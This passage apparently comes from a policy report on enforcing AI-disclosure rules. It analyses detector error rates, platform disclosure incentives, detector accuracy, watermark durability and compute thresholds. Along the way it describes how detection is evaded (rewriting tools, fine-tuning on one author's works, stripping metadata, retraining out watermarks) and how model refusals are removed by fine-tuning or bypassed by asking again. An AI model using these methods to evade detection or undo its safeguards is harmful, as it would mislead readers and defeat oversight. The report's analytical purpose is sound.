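Mixing human and AI material makes pooling much harder. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) sets bounds on the distance between human and machine writing when independent texts are joined. Under its lower bound, machine text that is half human in character needs four times as much material for the same guarantee. A publisher can also use AI for only some articles. If AI wrote 20 of the 200, the weak detector would flag six or more only about 6% of the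 time.

The bigger problem is that errors tend to recur for the same writer. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that each student's writing has its own distribution and that universities usually don't know which one an essay came from. In his illustration, the writing of one student in ten is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' honest work, or about 750 false accusations per 10,000 students. If the university instead caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland stresses that nobody has measured these quantities directly, so the example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't estimate its size at any real university.

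The students with the most false flags are also the hardest to deter. With a fine of €1,124, one of them would expect to pay at least €843 for an honest essay and €899 for an AI one, so using AI adds at most €56 to the expected fine.

Pooling can lose all its benefit if the detector's errors keep falling on the same writers. Suppose the weak detector's 1% false positive rate is an average, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the work of one in five honest writers and none of the others' work. Over 200 items, 94% of the writers it wrongly flags would collect six or more flags, exactly like someone who used AI for everything. The table assumes a gain of €1,000 per item and that one person in ten breaks the rule, on every item.

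| | Strong detector, one item | Weak detector, one item | Weak detector, 200 items, independent errors | Weak detector, 200 items, errors fall on one writer in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 5% | 94% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Smallest deterrent fine, per item | €1,124 | €25,000 | €1,085 | €1,333 |
| Honest person's expected loss, per item | €11 | €250 | €17 | €250 |
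| Share of accusations that are right | 91% | 36% | 87% | 36% |

In the last column, honest people lose as much on average as when the enforcer judged single items, and the share of correct accusations is no higher. The €1,333 fine would deter a writer who doesn't know how the detector treats her prose. A writer who knows she is in the unlucky fifth faces the same risk whether she cheats or not, so no fine deters her.

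Garland suggests that universities build a profile of each student's writing from several submissions, ask for drafts or hold oral examinations. An enforcer could similarly compare an online account's recent posts with work known to be its owner's. A rule aimed at accounts is therefore suited to regulating publishers who produce a lot of material under one name. It does nothing about the accounts clerk's fake video of the company director, because there is only one video. Publishers could also escape the rule by spreading their output over many accounts, unless something like the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose limits how many each person can open.

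Pooling works best against providers. An inspector who samples a chatbot's output knows that AI made every item, so an honest writer's style can't distort the result.

### When a platform gains from self-disclosure

So far the gain from hiding AI use has been a fixed number. On a platform, it depends on how much a label puts viewers off, which also affects whether creators will label their work voluntarily. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube that takes a share of creators' earnings. The platform can either look for AI content and label it itself, or require creators to disclose AI use and penalise those it catches hiding it.

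Each creator makes one item. A human-made item has a quality of 1, while an AI-made one costs less to make and has quality v, which may be higher or lower. When viewers learn that AI made an item, they value it at only a fraction a of its quality. This fraction varies between creators, from 0 for work that people value for its authenticity to 1 where nobody minds. The platform's detector is right with probability β. If it exposes a creator who hid AI use, viewers' valuation falls further, by a factor k, and the creator pays a penalty p. Production costs and the platform's commission are the same whether or not the creator discloses, so disclosure pays if

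p ≥ v × [(1 − β) − a(1 − βk)] / β.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If AI work is as good as human work (v = 1) and viewers halve its value once they know it is AI, the penalty must be at least 23% of what a human-made item earns. Creators whose viewers still give AI work more than about 77% of its value will disclose without any penalty. If the detector were right 90% of the time, that threshold would fall to about 36%, so the platform would need to threaten far fewer creators with a penalty.

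The platform earns more by requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI content and the money AI saves are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the requirement mostly discourages people from using AI and adds little value. If it is very good, labels and penalties reduce the audience for content that earns the platform money, so the platform's most profitable penalty falls to zero. In the model, mandatory disclosure always reduces both the amount of unlabelled AI content and creators' total profit. It raises the overall quality of posts only if AI content is worse than human content.

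These results rest on some generous assumptions. The detector is equally accurate on human and AI items, so at β = 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of human work. If 100 of 1,000 items came from AI, the platform would correctly flag 60 items and wrongly flag 360. Wu and colleagues assume that creators can clear all their human-made items on appeal without any loss, which sets f to zero in the deterrence formula. This leaves out much of the difficulty, because an appeal process that could reliably clear the 360 human items and still reject the 60 AI ones would be the accurate test of origin that enforcers lack. If appeals were slow or sometimes failed, the rule would also harm honest creators.

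Success in the model is also measured by the platform's profit, which is not why legislators want labels. In the model, once AI content is valuable enough, a better detector lowers the platform's profit because it exposes more of the popular items whose makers hid their use of AI. Such a platform has little commercial reason to look hard for unlabelled AI content, so a legislature that wants viewers to know what they are watching may have to require platforms to check, as China does.

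## How well AI output can be identified today

The worked examples about freelance writers used made-up error rates. On ordinary English prose from a chatbot, the best real detectors now do better than the strong detector in those examples, but they can do as badly as the weak one on deliberately disguised text. The evidence on images, audio and video is thinner, older and mostly discouraging.

### Ordinary AI text

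Pangram is a commercial detector trained on human and AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested version 4.1 on about 36,000 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers could trust were written by humans. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, but other tests point the same way.

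The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. No detector missed more than two of 297 passages that Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote from a short prompt. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

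These samples are large enough to show that false flags are rare, but not exactly how rare. One false flag in 9,687 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,000, and none in 495 is compatible with a rate of up to one in 165.

If a detector catches 97% of undisguised AI texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, a fine of about €1,031 would deter a violation worth €1,000, and an honest writer would lose about ten cents per text on average. Even if only one text in 100 broke the rule, 99% of flags would be correct, compared with 48% for the strong detector in the earlier example.

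Many warnings about AI detection concern free or outdated tools. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misjudged up to 78% of human text, while Pangram made almost no errors. Chatbots also used to be poor at identifying AI text. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written one of the magazine's stories. Desai and colleagues think this test would have been reasonable a few months later. On their sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

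Chatbots can also give reasons for their verdicts, which might appeal to a court, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. At most four of its verdicts on each question changed, no more than when they ran the same test again. A lawyer who cross-examined an expert on that explanation would be challenging something that had almost no effect on the verdicts.

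### Naming the company or the person

Victims of cloned voices rarely know whose tool the fraudster used, but the source of AI-written text has become easier to identify. Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An investigator would then know which company's logs to request.

The same method did much worse on the other eight developers in the test, naming the right one at most 35% of the time. It usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained their models on a rival's output. A claimant who relied on such a result could easily sue the wrong company, so the result can guide an inquiry but not replace the provider's records.

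Models can sometimes also name a human author. Without a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, and the usernames behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times on Reddit in the past year. In principle this could help police find an anonymous fraudster, but it works on people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that had not posted in the same forum before. A fraudster with a new account is therefore much harder to identify than a dissident or whistleblower who has published for years.

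### New models and specialist writing

A detector can also become much worse as soon as a developer releases a new model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a leading journal published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts.

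A detector trained on the model it was checking caught nearly all of that model's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but only 27% of the rewrites from GPT-5 and 4% of those from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two models' vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors, so a journal could compare a new model's word frequencies with those of older models to find out within days whether its detector needed checking.

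Running all 23 detectors together caught almost every AI rewrite but falsely flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Training detectors only on newer models doesn't solve the problem either, because people keep using old ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

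Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which conferences and journals were using at the time. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 80% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

Two differences between the tests may explain why this result is so far from the 97% that Desai and colleagues found. This test used Pangram 3.3.2, which was retired on 30 September 2026, and its abstracts were human work that a model had rewritten. The leading chatbots in Desai and colleagues' study also did worse on this kind of text. Fable 5.2, for example, recognised 81% of texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, compared with 96.5% of texts that came entirely from AI. Running Pangram 4.1 on the same rewrites would show whether the newer version detects them better. Testing the leading detectors in the first week after every major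 model release would show whether each new generation of models evades detection for a while.

Mathematics is another weak spot. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, had 15 models write missing proofs and paragraphs for papers from before ChatGPT. Pangram 4 caught only 32% of the proofs by leading models when it read text extracted from a PDF. If the researchers lowered its threshold until it flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 66%, so the product had picked up signs of AI that its default labels ignored. (They had only 3,000 human passages to set that threshold, so a rate of 0.1% rests on three of them.)

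Their own detector examines an image of the page, which preserves the formatting of formulas. It caught 92% of proofs at the same false positive rate, and more than 82% of passages when they lowered that rate to 0.01%. AI-generated proofs evidently leave traces, but a general detector set for ordinary prose will miss many of these proofs. The number of papers affected is growing, and the researchers estimate that AI generated 17.6% of the proof passages in mathematics papers on arXiv in August 2026.

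Detection accuracy also depends on a text's language and length. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught about 71% of AI text on a non-English benchmark. All three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Enforcing a rule against undeclared AI product reviews would often mean checking texts that short.

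### Edited and disguised text

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that detectors are more likely to flag an abstract that a researcher wrote herself and then asked a chatbot to improve the wording of than one that a chatbot wrote entirely and that was then put through a commercial tool that promises to make it undetectable.

Researchers had Gemini 3 Flash revise or replace each of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram 3.2 flagged 97% of the abstracts that the model wrote from the article alone. Among abstracts that the model only refined, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After a rewriting tool was applied to the AI versions, each detector flagged at most 4% of them.

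Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their flagging results support this, but the editing they tested went beyond proofreading. They asked the model to make the prose sound more human, which some universities would forbid. They also did not check whether the rewriting tool used for evasion preserved the scientific meaning. If it garbles the text, users have to spend time repairing it, which makes evasion less attractive.

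Enforcers could try to catch edited text by acting on "mixed" verdicts, which classify a text as partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting these verdicts and lowering the required confidence together raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Enforcers who want few false accusations therefore have to act only on clear "AI" verdicts and accept that some edited text will pass.

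AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. When Epoch AI had models copy the style of individual authors, Pangram missed 30 of 297 passages, GPTZero missed 32 and Originality.ai missed 53. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote.

Detection rates fell more when Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. Pangram caught 97% of the literary excerpts that models produced from a prompt, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned versions. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 91% to zero. The median cost was $81 per author.

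In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers compared excerpts without knowing that some came from AI. They preferred the human excerpt in 83% of comparisons when the AI had worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% after the AI had been fine-tuned. The study measured preference, not detection, although some of the writers said afterwards that they had expected to notice AI writing.

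GPT-4o is an old model, and detectors have improved since 2025, so the 3% may be out of date. Running Pangram 4.1 and the latest chatbots on the same excerpts would be an inexpensive way to check.

The table shows how much Pangram's results depend on the material. In Nakajima and Mizuno's rows, an AI text counts as caught if Pangram labeled it either AI-generated or AI-assisted.

| Material | Version | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Source |
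|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly AI text, many genres | 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 | Desai and colleagues |
| Passages from a short prompt | 3.3.2 | 297 of 297 | 0 of 495 | Epoch AI |
| Passages imitating an author | 3.3.2 | 267 of 297 | 0 of 495 | Epoch AI |
| Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | 3.3.2 | 374 of 400 | 1 of 5,000 | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 3.3.2 | 81 of 400 | 1 of 5,000 | Nakajima and Mizuno |
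| Proofs extracted from PDFs | 4, adjusted threshold | 66% | 0.1% | Huang and colleagues |
| AI abstracts after a rewriting tool | 3.2 | Under 4% | 0 of 306 | Karr and colleagues |
| Literary excerpts after fine-tuning | 2025 version | 3% | None | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

The figures in the human column hardly change from row to row. Pangram's makers seem to have been cautious about flagging text, so a flag is strong evidence that AI was involved in writing it, but a clean result proves very little.

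### Honest writers whom detectors flag

That caution may not protect everyone equally. Detectors did badly on non-native English writers in a 2023 experiment, though it used only 91 of their essays. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), but they wrongly flagged more of these essays after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary. The detectors were apparently treating plain wording as a sign of AI.

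Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, later reported that the gap between native and non-native writers existed only in texts below its 300-word minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that claim and notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. It also points out that plagiarism software can show an accused student the passage she supposedly copied, but a student flagged for AI use has nothing comparable to check.

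Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. The editing company supplied the data and employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the author and content stayed the same.

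A low false positive rate can also be misleading on its own, because a detector that flags almost nothing will rarely flag human work by mistake. Binoculars, the free detector with a false positive rate of 0% in that study, caught fewer than 1% of passages by leading models in Huang and colleagues' test.

Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, so their 2023 result no longer describes the best products, but the gap for non-native speakers may remain. If non-native speakers had written 2% of the 9,687 human texts in Desai and colleagues' study, or about 194 texts, a detector that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag about one in 65 texts by non-native speakers in general.

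Flag rates also differ by academic field. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged no abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests that theologians now use AI more often. But people's own style may also have changed, perhaps because they read so much AI prose. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to watch people write. For example, they could record writing sessions by several thousand people, including non-native speakers, autistic writers and theologians, and run current detectors on the resulting text.

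### Images, voices and video

People are bad at identifying AI output without help. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which people often did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes, and listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. AI output that combines video, sound and text seems easier to recognise than text or sound alone. The accounts clerk may therefore be slightly more likely to spot a fake video of the director than a fake telephone call.

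These studies probably overstate how well people can identify AI output today, because generators have improved since. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators available in October 2026, notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro can keep five characters consistent across pictures, so someone can make several images of an invented event that appear to confirm each other. An investigator who checks the images for contradictions may find none.

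In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-made videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Even if a deployer labels every deep fake as the law requires, many viewers may not notice or believe the label.

Detection software does well on test collections but much worse on real-world material. According to Bengio and colleagues, deepfake detectors score about 50% worse on deepfakes that have circulated than on the usual benchmarks. This is plausible because benchmarks often contain clean files from older generators, while a video on social media may come from a newer tool and have been compressed several times.

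That figure may still change. Text detectors looked poor in 2023 and are now very good on ordinary output, and image detectors may also have improved. A useful test would collect suspicious files from platforms every month, independently establish their origin from provider logs, confessions or original camera files, and report how many AI items each detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. A single accuracy score is of little use to a court, which needs to know how often the tool wrongly flags real photographs as AI-generated.

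### Whether marks survive

Marks that identify AI output can be lost in ordinary handling, so detecting AI output from the content itself still matters. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) removed the metadata that many platforms rely on just by saving an AI-generated video on his laptop and uploading it to a different platform. Cropping also defeated the labels. People do both every day, and neither requires an intent to deceive.

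Hidden watermarks should last longer, but there is little independent evidence of how much longer. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday tested Google's text watermark on a small open model's answers to five prompts (*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, 2025). The detector found the mark in four of the five original answers, but in none of the ten versions that another model had paraphrased or summarised.

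That test was very small. If a fifth of altered texts kept a readable mark, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in ten. Every score lay between 0.487 and 0.527, close to the 0.52 threshold, and one unaltered answer scored lower than its summary. A longer text or a different threshold might have changed the result.

The watermarks that providers introduced in 2026 may be better. An independent laboratory could find out by taking several thousand marked items from each provider, altering them in the ways the EU's Code of Practice lists, and publishing the share that the provider's detector still recognises. Until then, outsiders must rely mainly on the providers' claims.

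Bengio and colleagues conclude that skilled people can remove standalone watermarks or deceive the detectors that read them, especially with open-weight models. Someone who can deceive a detector might also make a genuine photograph appear to carry an AI mark, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss an embarrassing picture as fake. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues say that every technique, present or future, has limits and that technical marks should be only one of several measures.

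### What reaches the viewer

A mark helps a viewer only if the generator adds it, it survives, and the platform reads and displays it. Suppose 80% of AI videos on a platform come from tools that add marks, 70% of those marks survive, and the platform reads and displays 90% of the survivors. Viewers would see a label on only about half of the AI videos, even though each stage works most of the time.

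The first of these figures depends on commercial and legal pressure. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly chose not to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it feared losing users. The marking duty has since removed that choice in Europe. For images, Wu, Li and colleagues report that OpenAI documents both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for its current image model, and that Google documents a watermark for Nano Banana 2. They list no marks for xAI's Grok Imagine or ByteDance's Seedream, though the products may still have them. All of this rests on the companies' own descriptions, which only sampling by an inspector would confirm.

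Platforms seem to do worse at labelling AI content than providers do at marking it. Mantzarlis concludes that platforms accept fairly low detection of AI content from other companies' tools and leave disclosure to users. His own tests can't show what share of AI posts go unlabelled. To measure that, auditors would have to post several hundred items of known origin on each platform. These should include genuine photographs and output from many generators, some of it unaltered and some saved or cropped in ordinary ways. Auditors should record separately whether the mark survived and whether the platform showed a label. Otherwise a provider whose marks work could be blamed when a platform ignores them.

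Some companies could measure without an auditor how often their AI-generated images lose their identifying marks. Meta, for example, could keep fingerprints of the images it generates, match them against later uploads to its own platforms, and count how many return without a readable mark.

### Three kinds of user

Current detectors will nearly always catch someone who copies a few hundred words of English prose from a familiar model without trying to hide it. They may miss the text if it is short or mathematical, or if it comes from a model that the detector's makers have not yet seen, as the results for Muse-Glimmer show. Someone who posts a generated picture may also avoid detection by accident, because saving or cropping the file can strip its metadata. Tests in the week after each model release, and Meta's count of returning images, would show how often these accidents happen.

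A user who takes simple steps to avoid detection is much harder to catch from a single text. If a rewriting tool cuts the detection rate to 4% and the false positive rate stays at 0.01%, a fine would have to reach about €25,000 to deter a violation worth €1,000 to the user. An honest writer would lose about €2.50 per text on average to mistaken fines, and if one writer in ten broke the rule, about 98% of flags would be correct. An enforcer could act on these flags with some confidence, but there would be very few of them.

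Checking many articles can make detection easier. If the detector's errors are independent, a website with 200 such articles would almost certainly receive at least one flag, while a website with 200 human-written articles would have about a 2% chance of one. The errors may well not be independent, since a rewriting tool might cause the detector to miss every article of a certain kind.

Detector makers expect to catch up with tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection, while the tools' makers expect to stay ahead. A fair test would run each detector on text from rewriting tools updated after the detector's release. It would also ask readers whether the rewritten text keeps its original meaning, since a tool could otherwise avoid detection by producing nonsense.

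A determined user runs an open-weight model on his own computer, removes any marking code, and perhaps trains the model further on the kind of writing he wants to imitate. No provider has a log of the output, and an investigator has only the item itself. For text, the best available figures are the 3% and 0% from 2025. For images, the drop on circulating deepfakes suggests that software will miss many of them, though no one can yet say how many.

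It is unclear whether detectors missed text from fine-tuned models because no detector could tell it from human writing or because they had not seen anything like it. Researchers could train a new detector on the fine-tuned output for half of the authors and test it on the other half. If it caught most of that text, as Huang and colleagues' specialist detector did with proofs, the text would still contain detectable traces, and detector makers would need better training examples. If it failed too, the determined user may already be close to the theoretical limit, at least for short literary excerpts.

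## Whether upstream controls reach the systems that cause harm

Upstream controls would try to stop a determined user earlier, by regulating the chips, the developer or the release of the model he runs. Whether that would help depends on how much computation the model needed and who made it, and both vary widely from one harm to another.

### How much computation each harm needs

F5-TTS, an open voice model that researchers in Shanghai published in 2024, can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. Its makers trained it for a little over a week on eight A100 chips, the generation before Nvidia's H100. If the chips ran for ten days at their peak speed, the total would be

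8 chips × 240 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 2 × 10^21 operations.

The EU presumes systemic risk only when training a model took more than 10^25 operations, about 5,000 times more than training a voice-cloning model takes. Image generators need more computation than voice cloning, but still far less than the threshold. Stability AI reported 150,000 A100-hours for the first version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, which is at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations. People who want sexual images rarely train a model from scratch, and instead take one that somebody else released and train it a little further.

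Video has become cheap to make too. In 2025 Alibaba released a small open-weight video model that produces a five-second clip in about four minutes on a single high-end gaming card. A fraudster can therefore fake a video of a company director at home, without a cloud account that anyone could check.

For hacking, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models on its tests have always been closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. In April 2026, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps the institute had measured. Their developers don't publish training figures, but both models are almost certainly far above the EU threshold. The same seems true of general models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues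 report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Compute thresholds can miss specialised biology models. Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. President Biden's revoked executive order had set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but no threshold required them to.

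| System | Kind of harm that similar systems could serve | Training computation (operations) | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | Cloned voices | At most 2 × 10^21 | 5,000 times below |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | Fake intimate images | At most 1.7 × 10^23 | 60 times below |
| Evo 2 | Misuse of biological design | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4 to 5 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Misuse of a general model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost 4 times above |

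Thresholds therefore cover the companies whose models pose the most serious dangers but miss nearly all the systems that cause the harms people already report to the police.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses all of these options, because copies can circulate on private machines.

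The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can train the refusals away. In 2023, researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for users to recover. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI tried this in 2025 with texts relevant to biological weapons. Their models resisted 10,000 further steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method is also much better suited to withholding narrow expert knowledge than to preventing models from undressing people in photographs,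 since an image model that understands human bodies and clothing already has most of what it needs.

Developers can put a watermark into the weights themselves, so that users have no separate marking code to delete. Researchers at Meta did this in 2023 by retraining the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels. Their detector recognised more than 90% of pictures even after nine-tenths of the image had been cropped away, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. Another team then removed the mark by retraining the same part. Developers can also train language models to write watermarked text without extra code, but further training on ordinary text removes the watermark. A mark in the weights would therefore label the output of people who use a model unmodified, but little of the output of people who adapt models for abuse, since adapting the model can itself destroy the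 mark.

A ban on releasing weights would be easy to enforce against a domestic developer, because the file would be public and have the developer's name on it. The ban would be much less effective at keeping models out of circulation, since one leak or one foreign release is enough to make a model widely available. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it publicly. Today's strongest open-weight models mostly come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which California and the EU have little power to stop.

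### How many months behind

If open models trail closed ones by a fairly steady interval, controls on the leading developers delay harm by roughly that long. Estimates of the interval vary.

AISI tested models on 70 hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and one from seven months earlier in the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate.

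*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Together, the estimates don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. They suggest that a dangerous ability now found only in closed models will usually reach open ones in well under a year, although AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

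The value of a few months' head start depends on how defenders use it. A bank with early access to the best closed model can find and fix its own security flaws first. But Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start helps against that kind of attack only if software makers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

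Government review is weakest for open-weight models, where a mistaken release can't be undone. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August 2026.

### What wears down the thresholds

Training keeps getting cheaper. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of six operations gives

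6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained its model with about a twelfth of the computation Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched or beat Meta's on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The EU presumed systemic risk for Meta's model but not for DeepSeek's.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months per halving.

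Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that better methods let more people reach existing abilities and also let the companies with the most chips go further. A threshold set near the top therefore still covers the developers who meet new dangers first. It can't keep an old ability rare, and a legislator who wanted that would have to lower the threshold every year and regulate more and more developers.

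Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to address. In 2025 researchers further trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. This took 16 H100s for 26 minutes, at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. That figure excludes Alibaba's original training, which took most of the computation. Under laws that add later training to the total, like the FRONTIER Act, an addition of this size would barely change the total. The AI Act's preamble also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, but when a developer collects answers from a rival's chatbot, that computation runs on the rival's machines.

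In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This might help explain why Desai and colleagues' classifier kept mistaking Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Defenders of upstream controls argue that companies can slow distillation by checking who their customers are, because a copier needs access to the original model. That's plausible for a campaign of 16 million exchanges but much less so for one of 1,000.

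Developers also get more from a finished model by letting it compute longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues say this has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science. In a 2024 test on visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at a modest setting and 88% with 172 times as much computation. Training thresholds do not count this extra computation. Supporters of chip controls see an advantage here, since running thousands of copies at length requires a data centre. But small-scale use costs very little. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also noticeably worse, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

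### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese developer can use restricted chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase of hard drives. They carried 80 terabytes of training data to a data centre where their company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap in export controls.

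Others smuggle the chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's and falsely described the goods in shipping papers.

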